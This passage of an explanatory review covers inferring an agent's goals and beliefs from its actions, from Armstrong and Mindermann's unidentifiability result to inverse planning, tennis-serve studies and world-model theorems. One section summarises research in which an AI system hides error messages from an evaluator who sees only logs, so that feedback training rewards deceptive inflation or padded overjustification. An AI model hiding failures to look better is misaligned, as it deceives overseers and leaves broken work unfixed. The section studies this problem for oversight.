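Many of these alternative explanations seem contrived, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that preferring the simplest explanation isn't enough to identify the right one. They split an explanation into a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes everything that affects how the agent pursues its goal, such as false beliefs, biases and forgetfulness.

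Without further assumptions, any reward function fits any policy, because the planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour. Unlike the ambiguity caused by reward shaping, this ambiguity can remain even if the observer sees the agent in many different environments. It also makes acting on the agent's behalf risky. Whatever a helper does, its shortfall from the best result under some possible reward function is at least half the largest shortfall that any policy could have under any reward function.

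These explanations all fit Sally if her policy is to open the basket:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Does what seems best, given that she didn't see Anne move the marble | 1 for finding the marble |
| Does what seems worst, given that she didn't see Anne move the marble | −1 for finding the marble |
| Opens the basket whatever the reward is | 0 for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for opening the basket, 0 for opening the box |
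| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for opening the basket, 0 for opening the box |

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Every explanation that fits must contain enough information to work out the policy, so none can be much simpler than the policy. The last three rows of the table need little more than a description of the policy and a few lines of code, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. The second row only adds two minus signs to the first, so we can't use simplicity to decide whether Sally wants the marble or wants to avoid it.

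These results depend on the programming language. In an artificial language, a single character could stand for the entire correct explanation, making that explanation the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as changing a sign, have short programs. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, but this requirement seems modest.

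Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the correct explanation of a human being is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to get such details right, whereas a planner that just repeats the policy doesn't need to distinguish mistakes from other choices. If the conjecture is true, choosing the simplest explanation means choosing a wrong one. Under the usual formula, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's initial probability, so a correct explanation 20 bits longer would start out about a million times less likely. If the conjecture is false, the correct explanation may do no better than tie with the others.

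One possible reply is that the shortest program for a policy may reveal the goal. The shortest description of how a strong chess program plays probably includes a search for checkmate. Someone could put that search in the planner and set the reward to zero, but an observer could still find it. The observer therefore has good reason to look at how a short program works as well as how long it is, but then needs a rule for deciding which part of the program counts as the goal. Looking at how the program works also helps much less with Sally, whose policy is too simple to contain such a search.

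### Moving the complexity around

The planner combines several things that Rogers separates into layers. In *Goal-directedness*, Rogers conjectures that an observer can explain any behaviour by making one layer complicated enough and keeping the others as simple as possible. The table applies this conjecture to a case where Sally walks away without opening either container.

| Complicated layer | Explanation | Status of the general claim |
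|---|---|---|
| Attributed model | She wants the marble but thinks both containers are nailed shut | Not proved |
| Goal | She wants to take exactly the steps that she took | Proved by Rohin Shah, according to Rogers |
| Knowledge | She wants the marble but doesn't know where it is | Not proved |
| Reasoning | She wants the marble, but her way of planning always leads her to walk away | "More or less" shown by Armstrong's argument, according to Rogers |

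The theorem about deterministic policies nearly proves the claim about the attributed model. Its goal is always simple, to succeed at least once, and the environment accounts for the rest of the policy. However, the environment also determines what counts as success, so we could just as well say that the complexity is in the goal.

The claim about knowledge looks false as Rogers words it. Suppose Sally wants the marble, knows that it is in one of the two containers, and reasons perfectly. She must give at least one container a 50% chance or better of holding it. Walking away gives her no chance of getting it, so not knowing where it is can't explain why she leaves. More generally, limited knowledge alone can't explain an action that is worse than some alternative in every state the agent considers possible. An observer who sees such an action learns that the agent has another goal, an inaccurate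 belief or a flaw in reasoning. Rogers admits that the conjecture is too vague to prove, and hopes that someone will prove or disprove a precise version.

Rogers also expects each layer to need about the same complexity. If so, their total complexity won't show which one is responsible for the agent's behaviour. A penalty for complexity still helps, because it counts against an explanation that has to list every action separately. But it can't rule out an explanation that is both wrong and short. For example, the belief that opening the box ruins everything and the wish for an empty container each take only one sentence to state.

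### Charity

People regularly work out what others believe and want, so they must be relying on something besides behaviour and simplicity. Philosophers have often suggested that they rely on a principle of charity. Donald Davidson and David Lewis each wrote a paper called *Radical Interpretation* (1973 and 1974) about how to understand a stranger from scratch. In Davidson's version of the principle, the interpreter attributes beliefs that are mostly true by the interpreter's own standards. In Lewis's, the interpreter attributes the beliefs and desires that the stranger ought to have given their life history, which are roughly those we would have in their place, including any reasonable mistakes.

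Davidson's principle gives the wrong result for Sally if it is applied to a single belief, because only the empty-container explanation makes her right about where the marble is. But Davidson meant the principle to apply to a person's beliefs as a whole, and he allowed for mistakes that the interpreter can explain. Lewis's version and Dennett's rule both favour the marble explanation.

Lewis's principle also covers desires, so it counts against some of the exchanges between probability and utility. It would be odd for Sally to value a prize four times as much when the marble is in the basket, so we should prefer the explanation with an 80–20 belief. But a woman could reasonably value money more if her husband lives. To separate her belief from her utility, we need to know what evidence she has. If a good doctor told her that her husband had a 10% chance of recovery, it is charitable to assume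 that she believes it. We can then infer from her bets that money would be worth three times as much to her if he recovered.

People often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann argue from their results that behaviour and a preference for simple explanations can't produce this agreement. They conclude that people must share other assumptions, which they call normative assumptions. A program that infers goals from actions would need such assumptions too.

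But this agreement is far from complete, and it doesn't show that the assumptions are true. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Joan Miller's (1984) study, which found that Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Charity probably works as well as it does because people are similar to one another. It is less reliable for a wasp, because it is hard to say what we would believe and want in its place.

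### Assuming that beliefs match the facts

Economists often make a more precise assumption, called rational expectations, that an agent assigns the true probabilities to the results of its actions. The observer can then estimate these probabilities from data and treat them as the agent's beliefs. Rawat and Rust call this "a strong identifying assumption". It removes four of the nine unknowns in the case with two states and two actions, but the ambiguity from reward shaping remains.

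The assumption of rational expectations allows for limited knowledge. If Anne moves the marble one day in ten, the assumption implies that Sally assigns a probability of 0.9 to the marble being in the basket, even on the days when it isn't.

But the assumption rules out inaccurate beliefs. If Anne starts moving the marble nine days in ten and Sally doesn't realise, the observer will assume Sally believes the marble has a 0.1 probability of being in the basket, and conclude that she wants an empty container.

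The assumption is therefore most reasonable when the agent has had plenty of time to learn and nothing has changed recently. Just after a change, when the assumption is least reasonable, an observer often most needs to know whether the agent has a different goal or only outdated beliefs.

An observer can also assume the goal and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Anderson and colleagues (2025) of how professional tennis players choose the direction of their serves. The study assumes that a player gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With some further assumptions about the form of the players' beliefs, their choices reveal how likely they think each serve is to help them win. The assumed goal is very plausible for a professional in a competitive match, but in an exhibition match, where players also want to entertain the crowd, the same method could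 mistake a crowd-pleasing serve for one the player expects to win with.

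## Inferring beliefs and goals together from observed actions

An observer can avoid assuming either Sally's goal or her beliefs by assigning probabilities to both and revising them when she acts. Cognitive scientists call this inverse planning, because planning goes from goals and beliefs to actions and the observer works in the opposite direction. Sally's behaviour alone is not enough to separate her beliefs from her goal, so the observer uses other knowledge, such as where she has been and what people usually want, to set the prior probabilities.

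### The method on the two-box example

The method has four steps:

1. List the possible pairs of a goal and a belief, and give each pair a prior probability.
2. For each pair, plan as an agent with that goal and belief would, and work out how likely it is to take each action.
3. Multiply each pair's prior by the probability it gives to the action the agent actually took.
4. Divide each result by the sum of all the results, so that they add up to 1.

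The last two steps are Bayes' rule:

P(goal, belief | action) = P(action | goal, belief) × P(goal, belief) / P(action)

Suppose the observer at first thinks there is an 80% chance that Sally wants her marble and a 20% chance that she wants an empty container. Sally was out of the room when Anne moved the marble from the basket to the box, so the observer thinks there is a 95% chance that she believes it is in the basket and a 5% chance that she knows it is in the box. The observer treats her goal and her belief as independent, and expects her to take her best option 90% of the time. Sally then opens the basket.

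| Goal | Where she thinks the marble is | Prior | Chance of opening the basket | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marble | Basket | 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 | 0.9 | 0.684 | 95.5% |
| Marble | Box | 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.6% |
| Empty container | Basket | 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 | 0.1 | 0.019 | 2.7% |
| Empty container | Box | 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 1.3% |

The products add up to 0.716. The probability that Sally wants the marble is therefore (0.684 + 0.004) / 0.716, or about 96%.

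A second observer has the same priors about her goal but assumes she knows where the marble is. Opening the basket is then a mistake if she wants the marble, and the right choice if she wants an empty container. The products are 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so the probability that she wants the marble is 0.08 / 0.26, or about 31%. This observer therefore concludes that she probably wants an empty container, while the first concluded from the same action that she probably wants the marble.

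If Sally had opened the box instead, the first observer would have put the probability that she wanted the marble at 39%. Learning her goal would then also have revealed something about her belief. If she wanted the marble, there would be a 68% chance that she had thought it was in the basket and opened the box by mistake. If she wanted an empty container, the chance that she had thought the marble was in the basket would be over 99%.

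The conclusion depends heavily on the priors. Before Sally acted, the first row of the table was 76 times as likely as the last, and it still is afterwards, because both rows give the same probability to what she did. Watching her open the basket every day would not change this ratio. An observer who started out thinking all four rows equally likely would conclude that there is a 50% chance she wants the marble.

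For a longer series of actions, the observer repeats the calculation after each one and updates each belief on the list to allow for what the agent has just seen. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) does this by listing every combination of a goal and a starting state of the world, then reweighting them after every action. It assumes that the agent knows the true state, so inferring what the agent believes is the same as inferring what the world is like. That makes sense when the agent can see more than the observer, but not for Sally, who has seen less. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2024) is more flexible because it lets the prior over the agent's beliefs depend on the true state, so an observer can assume that agents are usually right, but not always.

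### The food trucks

In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) tested whether people's judgements follow this method. In their main example, a hungry student leaves his office to find lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) sometimes come to campus, but there are only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean truck.

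People who watched this scene judged that the student liked Mexican food best, although the Mexican truck wasn't there, and that he had probably expected to find it in the far spot. He would not have walked past the Korean truck if Korean had been his favourite, and he would have stayed at the Lebanese truck when he found it if he had liked Lebanese better than Korean. An observer who assumed that the student knew where all the trucks were would have no good explanation for the walk.

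The computer model includes a range of possible values for each truck and a range of possible beliefs about the far spot. The student sees whatever is in his line of sight and updates his belief by Bayes' rule, and each step he takes slightly lowers his total reward. A rationality parameter, which the researchers fitted to people's answers, allows for mistakes.

Sixteen people rated what the student wanted and what he had believed in 73 scenes like this one. In a second experiment, viewers couldn't see the food carts, though the student sometimes could, and they had to infer where the carts were from his path. They knew that he liked Afghan food best, then Burmese, then Colombian, and that the Afghan and Burmese carts might be closed. Suppose he sees the north spot, goes to look at the west spot, and returns to the north. The Burmese cart is probably in the north and the Afghan cart in the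 west, but closed. If he had found the Colombian cart in the west, he would have gone on to look for the Afghan cart in the east.

The table shows how closely people's answers correlated with the full model and with three simpler ones. A perfect match would be 1.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Cart locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| The agent knows everything | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
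| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Cues from movement, with no mental states | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Leaving out false beliefs made the model worse at predicting people's judgements about both desires and beliefs, as we would expect if people infer the two together. But in the first experiment, a model based on simple movement cues, such as "he is walking towards that spot, so he thinks the truck is there", matched people's judgements about beliefs as well as the full model did. Baker and colleagues point out that its predictions fell mostly into two clusters and missed the finer differences between scenes. It also needed 10 fitted weights in the first experiment and 48 in the second, where it still did much worse than the full model.

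These correlations measure agreement with other observers rather than accuracy, because the cartoon student has no real favourite food. The researchers also left out five scenes in which the student's path was inconsistent with rational behaviour, though real people often take such paths.

### Temptation or a closed shop

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) extended the method to agents who have both false beliefs and a systematic weakness, hyperbolic discounting, which means dividing the value of a reward by 1 + k × delay. If k is 1 and the delay is in days, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so the agent would rather have $100 now. But $110 in 31 days is worth slightly more than $100 in 30 days ($3.44 against $3.23). When the 30th day comes, the agent will change its mind and take the $100.

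In one example, Alice and Beth both want to eat at a vegetarian café. Alice takes the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop, and gives in to temptation. Beth knows she would do the same, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. An observer who treated every departure from the best plan as random error would miss the pattern in both cases.

If Beth's detour passes a closed noodle shop, another possible explanation is that she wanted noodles and went to the café only after finding the shop shut. The model infers beliefs, preferences and discounting together, so its estimate of her preferences can depend on what she believed. Her route suggests that she likes noodles a lot if she was confident that the shop was open, but it is no evidence either way if she knew it was closed.

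Evans and colleagues then asked people to explain the same two routes. In the first experiment, 120 people knew that the agent had accurate beliefs, and they had already seen evidence that the agent preferred the café. They rated explanations based on temptation, or on avoiding it, highest. In the second experiment, 71 people had neither piece of information and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and the model's three most likely explanations matched theirs. The change probably reflects both differences between the experiments, so it doesn't isolate the effect of assuming accurate beliefs.

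A third experiment showed the agent eating at the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The model gave a 59% probability that the agent really preferred the café, because one of the doughnut trips looked like a lapse and the café trip looked like a deliberate effort to avoid temptation. Of the 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% also thought it preferred the café. Such a near-even split does not strongly support the model, but it shows that many people don't simply count choices. The researchers want a better standard than human judgement for future work.

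### Users who misunderstand the controls

A false belief about how the world works can take many more forms than a false belief about whether a shop is open. To deal with this, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, have an observer first watch people do tasks with known goals. The observer infers what people think their actions do, then uses that to infer their goals in new tasks.

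Suppose a robot's joystick is wired backwards, so that pushing it left sends the robot right, and the player doesn't realise. We first ask him to reach the left-hand door, and he pushes left. From this alone, we might think he believes that every push leads to the left-hand door. We then ask him to reach the right-hand door, and he pushes right, which rules that out. If he later pushes left when we don't know his goal, we can infer that he wants the left-hand door, even though the robot heads for the right-hand one. An observer who assumed he understood the wiring would wrongly infer that he wanted the right-hand door.

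Reddy and colleagues use the same reasoning in their algorithm. It searches for one set of beliefs about the effects of actions that makes the player's choices close to optimal on all the known tasks. Restricting these beliefs to outcomes that some action could really produce improved accuracy when the player's beliefs were close to the truth.

In a simulated grid, a standard method failed to learn what the simulated user wanted when it assumed the user's beliefs were accurate. It recovered the goals accurately when it instead used beliefs that had first been learned from known tasks. Another method, which tried to learn the beliefs and goals at the same time, did better than chance but much worse than this two-stage method. This fits Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that we can't work out an agent's goals and errors from its behaviour without further assumptions.

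The researchers also tested 12 people on Lunar Lander, a video game in which players fire thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Most players crashed often, as though they underestimated gravity. According to the algorithm, their actions would have made more sense in a slower version of the game. To help them, it estimated where each player expected the craft to go and chose the action that would actually take it there. Players then landed successfully more often and crashed less. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

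This is good evidence that the assistance worked, but weaker evidence that the algorithm had found the players' actual beliefs. The assistance also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, and a slower craft may be easier to land whatever the player believes. Reddy and colleagues also note that people may know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because the real one is too hard to calculate with.

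### Using a language model to list the possibilities

In all of these studies, researchers decided by hand what kinds of goals and beliefs to consider. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model for this instead. The model reads a story, suggests a few beliefs or goals a character might have, and estimates how likely the character's actions would be given each one. A program then combines these estimates using Bayes' rule.

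In one example, a florist named Kavya sees some fresh roses in her shop. A monkey sneaks in and damages them without her knowledge, and she starts to arrange them in a bouquet. The program first models only the state of the roses, what she observed and what she believes, and gives a 50% probability that she thinks they are fresh. It then adds her action and her goal of making a beautiful bouquet. Using damaged roses would not serve this goal, so the probability rises to 97%.

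The program decides whether it needs a more detailed explanation by calculating a score:

score = −(uncertainty about the answer) − 0.02 × (number of mental variables)

Entropy measures uncertainty, and is 0.693 for a coin toss and 0 for a certain answer. The program stops when the score is at least −0.693. Kavya's first explanation scored −0.733 and her second −0.195.

This rule favours confident explanations, but an explanation that leaves out false beliefs can be confident and wrong. If the program started with only Sally's goal and used the same numbers as the observer who assumes Sally knows everything, it would assign a 69% probability to her wanting an empty container. The score would be about −0.64, high enough for the program to stop before considering her beliefs.

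The method still averaged 81% on five sets of test questions, compared with 63% for GPT-4o, the language model it was built on, when answering directly. Explanations that the researchers designed by hand for each test averaged 83%. In the set that includes Kavya's story, the method improved most over GPT-4o on questions that, like hers, required working backwards from an action to a false belief, raising accuracy from 62% to 78.5%. GPT-4o already got 88.5% on questions that required predicting what a character with a false belief would think or do from what they had seen.

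On one test that combined video and text, Zhang and colleagues report 62% accuracy on goals and 89% on beliefs. Their example of a belief question states the goal: if Mark has been trying to get a salmon, does he think there is one in the microwave he is about to open? Questions like this avoid the hardest part of the problem, which is inferring the goal and the belief together. The comparison models all date from early 2025 or before, and current models are much stronger, so adding inverse planning may now help less.

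*Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) also applies inverse planning to this kind of problem. It represents the agent's belief as probabilities over where an object might be and updates them as the agent looks inside containers.

### When uncertainty makes goals easier to infer

An agent's ignorance can also help an observer infer its preferences, as Laidlaw and Russell (2021) prove in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*. For example, whether to quarantine a traveller who has some symptoms and no test result depends on how much the decision-maker values public health and individual freedom, so an observer can learn about those values from the decision. If a perfect test had shown the traveller to be healthy, nobody would quarantine them, and the observer would learn nothing about the decision-maker's values.

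The main example is a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating someone who isn't having one, and let 1 − c be the loss from failing to treat someone who is. (Only the ratio between these losses affects the decision.) If the probability of a heart attack is q, the expected loss is c(1 − q) with treatment and (1 − c)q without it. The doctor should therefore treat the patient whenever q is at least c.

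An observer can find c by looking for the probability at which the doctor starts to treat patients. If she treats those with a 20% chance or more and nobody below that, c is 0.2, so she considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. To be at least 1 − δ sure of finding c to within ε, the observer needs at most this many decisions:

ln(2/δ) / (pε)

Here p roughly measures how common it is for a patient's probability to be close to c. If patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, p is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If patients near c are only a tenth as common, the observer needs 738 decisions. If every diagnosis is certain, no number of decisions will be enough, because whatever the value of c, the doctor would treat exactly the patients who are having heart attacks.

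The theorem covers one-off choices between two options by someone who minimises expected cost. It also assumes that the doctor and the observer both know the true probabilities. The observer needs this last condition to separate her goal from her beliefs. Suppose she overestimates risk and starts treating patients when their chance of a heart attack is 10%, because she thinks it is 20%. An observer who uses the true probabilities will conclude that she considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, when she really considers it four times as bad. The theorem therefore allows for limited knowledge but not for inaccurate beliefs.

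Laidlaw and Russell allow for some poor decisions. For example, a doctor in a hurry might look only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the observer knows this, much the same formula applies. If the observer knows only that the doctor may be ignoring something, the observer can still find c under some technical conditions, but the number of decisions needed grows with the square of the desired precision. But if the observer knows only that the doctor's decisions are close to the best possible, even unlimited data won't determine c exactly.

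### When the observer is wrong about the beliefs

More data can make the inferred goal less accurate if the observer attributes the wrong beliefs to the agent. The observer who assumed that Sally knew where the marble was put the chance that she wanted it at 31%. If he watches on two more days when Anne has secretly moved the marble, and Sally opens the basket each time, his estimate falls to 5% and then to about 0.5%. He is now almost certain of the wrong goal, although his arithmetic is correct.

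Steinhardt and Evans discuss this problem in an essay about inferring human values. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes they knew it was closed will conclude that they wanted a walk and not a drink. If someone takes a drug that doesn't work, they may think it works, they may have picked up the wrong pill, or they may want its side effects. Someone who keeps having to reset a forgotten password might seem to enjoy resetting passwords. Forgetting a password is particularly hard to model because people forget some strings of characters and not others.

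The observer may also underestimate what the agent knows, which can make a sensible plan look irrational. If the observer wrongly thinks an action is available to the agent, the agent will appear to be avoiding it on purpose.

A model that is wrong about a person's goal can still predict most of their actions correctly. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on the hundredth. A model in which this person enjoys boring tasks will be right 99% of the time. A model with the right goal but a slight error about how the tasks lead to it could easily do worse. They suggest paying special attention to the predictions that depend most on the goal, in this case the one for the last day.

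A more flexible model can help an observer avoid wrong conclusions about an agent's goals. In one of their simulations, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task that she cares about, and she leaves it until the last day. After six days, an observer whose model allows only for random mistakes is very confident that she doesn't care about the task, while an observer whose model also allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident of this. The observer doesn't need to know in advance that Alice procrastinates, but the model has to include that possibility.

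### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Developers of AI systems face this problem when they use reinforcement learning from human feedback. Human evaluators compare examples of what an AI system did, a program infers a reward function from their choices, and further training teaches the system to earn that reward. The evaluators are the agents whose goals the program infers. The standard method assumes that they see everything relevant, but they may see only a log or a final answer.

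In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out what happens when this assumption is false. In their first example, an AI system that can hide error messages has to install some software, and the evaluator reads only the log. If the log doesn't mention the software, the evaluator can't tell whether the system skipped the installation or tried it, failed and hid the error.

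An example with invented numbers shows how this goes wrong. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6 to the evaluator, skipping it is worth 0, a failure with an error message is worth −4, and a hidden failure is worth −6 because nobody knows to fix it. Half of all attempts fail. When the log has no message about the installation, the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the system skipped the installation, so she values that outcome at 0.1 × −6 = −0.6.

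| What the system does | How good it looks to the evaluator | How good it really is |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the installation | −0.6 | 0 |
| Installs and shows any errors | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−4) = 1 | 1 |
| Installs and hides any errors | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−0.6) = 2.7 | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−6) = 0 |

The evaluator wants working software and accurate logs. A program that assumes she sees everything will infer that she likes what happens when the system hides its errors, so training then teaches the system to hide them. This would stop only if she thought at least two-thirds of silent logs hid a failure.

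Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In the second example, the log shows nothing when an installation succeeds, and the evaluator suspects the system skipped the job. The system then learns to produce long, detailed logs, which she doesn't want to read, to prove that it did the work. Lang and colleagues compare this to a student who spends an entire hour with a supervisor describing last week's work in detail, leaving no time to plan what to do next.

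They call the first problem deceptive inflation, where the system looks better by making the evaluator overestimate it more. They call the second overjustification, where the system sacrifices real value to stop her underestimating it. They prove that if the same events always produce the same log, and training selects a policy that isn't truly the best over one that is, the selected policy must show at least one of these problems compared with the rejected one. The definitions concern only what happens to the evaluator's estimates, so a system can meet them without intending to deceive anyone.

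The obvious remedy is to include the evaluator's beliefs when inferring what she wants. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated evaluators whose beliefs they knew exactly. The standard method failed in all four of their tests, and the method that included the evaluator's beliefs found the best policy in three. In the fourth, the system still learned to hide errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the system was set to hide errors, so only the average value the evaluator gives to these two possibilities can be inferred from her choices. A reward function that gives a very high value to one and a low value to the other can fit those choices perfectly. Lang and colleagues say one of the three successes was luck, because the evaluator's choices there didn't fully determine the reward either.

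If an evaluator's choices are enough to identify her goal, a small enough error in modelling her beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred goal. But real evaluators differ, and nobody has a complete record of what each would believe after reading each possible log. Lang and colleagues think it may be more practical to model only what evaluators expect about the features they care about, such as whether the software works. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) follows up this work.

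## Experiments that change beliefs, goals or surroundings

Watching Sally open the basket can't tell us whether she wants the marble or an empty container, but we can find out by showing her that the marble is in the box. Both explanations then give her the same belief, so they make different predictions:

| Goal | Chance of opening the basket before she sees the marble, β = 5 | Chance afterwards, β = 5 | Chance afterwards, β = 1 |
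|---|---|---|---|
| Marble | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Empty container | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.73 |

If Sally opens the box, the odds that she wants the marble go up by a factor of e^β, which is about 148 if β is 5 and about 2.7 if β is 1. If β is 1, getting the same result five times in a row also raises the odds by a factor of about 148.

Opening the box is also evidence against the idea that she always opens the basket or likes opening it. It does not rule out that she wants to avoid the marble and chooses the action that seems worst for avoiding it, since she would then open the box too.

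The experiment works because it changes one part of the explanation in a known way and leaves the rest alone. Other designs use the same principle:

| What the observer changes | What must stay the same | What the observer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's goal | Its beliefs | Its beliefs, if it pursues the goals it is given |
| Its surroundings | Its goal | Its goal, if it knows about the change |
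| Its beliefs | Its goal | Its goal, if it accepts the new beliefs |
| The subject of a bet | The value of the prize to the agent | Its beliefs |

### Tennis players who want to win

Sometimes the observer doesn't need to change the goal because it seems obvious, as in Anderson, Rosen and colleagues' *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (2025), mentioned earlier.

In tennis, a server can aim to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body, and gets a second try if the first serve misses. The same player serves for a whole service game, which ends when someone has at least four points and a lead of two. Volunteers have recorded the direction and result of each serve in many matches, typically giving 100 to 200 service games for each pairing of server and receiver. From these records, Anderson and colleagues estimated how often each kind of serve goes in and wins the point. They also estimated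 what the server would have to believe about these chances for his choices to make sense. If his beliefs are accurate, the two sets of estimates should match.

When the assumed goal was to win the whole service game, the win rates implied by players' inferred beliefs usually didn't match their actual win rates. Nadal won 79% of his service games against Federer, but the beliefs inferred from his serves implied that he would win only 64%. For Murray serving to Djokovic, the figures were 72% and 58%. Such experienced players are unlikely to underrate themselves so badly.

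Anderson and colleagues therefore tried two narrower goals, winning the current point and winning with the current serve. They compared these with the goal of winning the whole game on ten pairings of elite players, using a score that rewards accurate predictions and penalises complexity. Winning the point scored best for four pairings, winning with the current serve for three, and winning the whole game for one. For the other two, a description of the player's habits that didn't mention a goal scored best. If Nadal was playing for each point, his inferred beliefs implied that he would win 81% of his service games against Federer, which is close to the actual figure.

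Nadal may still care about winning the game. If the direction of one serve has no effect on later serves, playing for each point is also the best way to win the game. If it does, he may want to win the game but not plan that far ahead. In Rogers's scheme, the change would then be in the reasoning layer, not the goal.

The inferred beliefs still made the three serve directions look more equal than they were. Anderson and colleagues calculate that by always choosing the best direction, Nadal could raise his chance of winning a service game against Djokovic from 71% to almost 92%, as long as Djokovic didn't adapt. They blame such missed opportunities mainly on false beliefs rather than an inability to plan. But Djokovic would eventually adapt, as they acknowledge. A player who varied his serve to prevent this would miss some of the same gains even if he had no false beliefs.

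Asking players what they are trying to do may not help much. *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve* (2026) reports an experiment in which college players named targets that were riskier than was best for them, but their serves centred on a safer spot, much closer to the best one. An observer who relied on the stated targets would have underestimated the players' judgement.

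### Agents that accept any goal

An observer who sets an agent's goal can be surer of what that goal is. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that accepts instructions, such as a maintenance robot. They prove that if such an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, an observer can work out from its choices what it expects its actions to do.

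The method is to give the agent a choice between two goals that can't both be achieved. Suppose a robot tries to open a stiff lid, which works 70% of the time, and we want to know what success rate it expects. We tell it to do one of two things:

- press the green button, then make ten attempts of which at most k succeed
- press the red button, then make ten attempts of which more than k succeed.

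It has to try equally hard in both cases, so the button it presses shows which result it thinks is more likely. We repeat the question with different values of k:

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k successes | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Red |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Red |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Green |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Green |

A robot that knows how stiff the lid is will switch from red to green when k reaches 7, so we can infer that it expects about seven successes in ten attempts. Asking about more attempts gives a more precise estimate.

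The theorem also covers agents that sometimes choose badly. Let n be the largest number of sub-goals in any sequence the agent can handle, and suppose its chance of achieving any such goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the error in the observer's estimate of P is at most:

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With P = 0.7, n = 201 and δ = 0.2, the bound is about 0.05. For a much less reliable agent, with δ = 0.9, it is about 0.14. The bound shrinks as n grows, so even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if it does this well on long enough goals. But the agent can still be badly wrong about rare events. For P = 0.01 and δ = 0.2, the bound is 0.011, which is larger than P itself, so the agent might think that the event never happens.

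Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate results reveals nothing useful about these probabilities. Roughly speaking, its choices show which action it thinks is more likely to succeed, but not how likely. Similarly, if Sally wants the marble and makes no mistakes, opening the basket shows that she puts p above one half, but p could be 0.6 or 0.9.

The proof assumes that the world has a finite number of states, that the agent can always get from any state to any other, and that the rules don't change. It also assumes that the agent sees which state it is in and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the last two assumptions. If the agent can choose at random, δ must be less than a half. An agent that pressed a button at random would succeed half the time at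 every either-or goal of this kind. That is always at least half the best possible chance, so the agent would meet the requirement for δ = 0.5 without knowing anything about the lid.

Randomness also makes the estimate less precise. For the same lid, n and δ, Cifuentes's bound is about 0.08 instead of 0.05. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original proof required.

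We can't rely on these theorems to find an agent's false beliefs, because they assume that the agent does well in the real world. Suppose the robot wrongly thinks the lid opens only half the time, but otherwise reasons perfectly. It will switch to green at k = 5, and we will correctly infer that it expects a success rate of about one half. But its choice at k = 5 has a 15% chance of success, while the alternative has an 85% chance, so its δ must be at least 0.82. The method still works here because the robot plans well given its own beliefs, but the theorems don't assume this. If we knew only that the robot often failed, we couldn't tell whether it believed the wrong success rate or pressed the wrong button.

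### Moving the doors

We can also learn about an agent's goal by changing its surroundings. Most early methods for inferring goals used a single environment, which isn't enough to distinguish rewards that differ only by reward shaping. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity, such as whether every reward has been doubled, is unavoidable but fairly superficial because it doesn't change which policy is best. Experimental ambiguity arises when the agent has not yet faced a situation where the possible goals call for different actions, and the observer can remove it by choosing the right environments.

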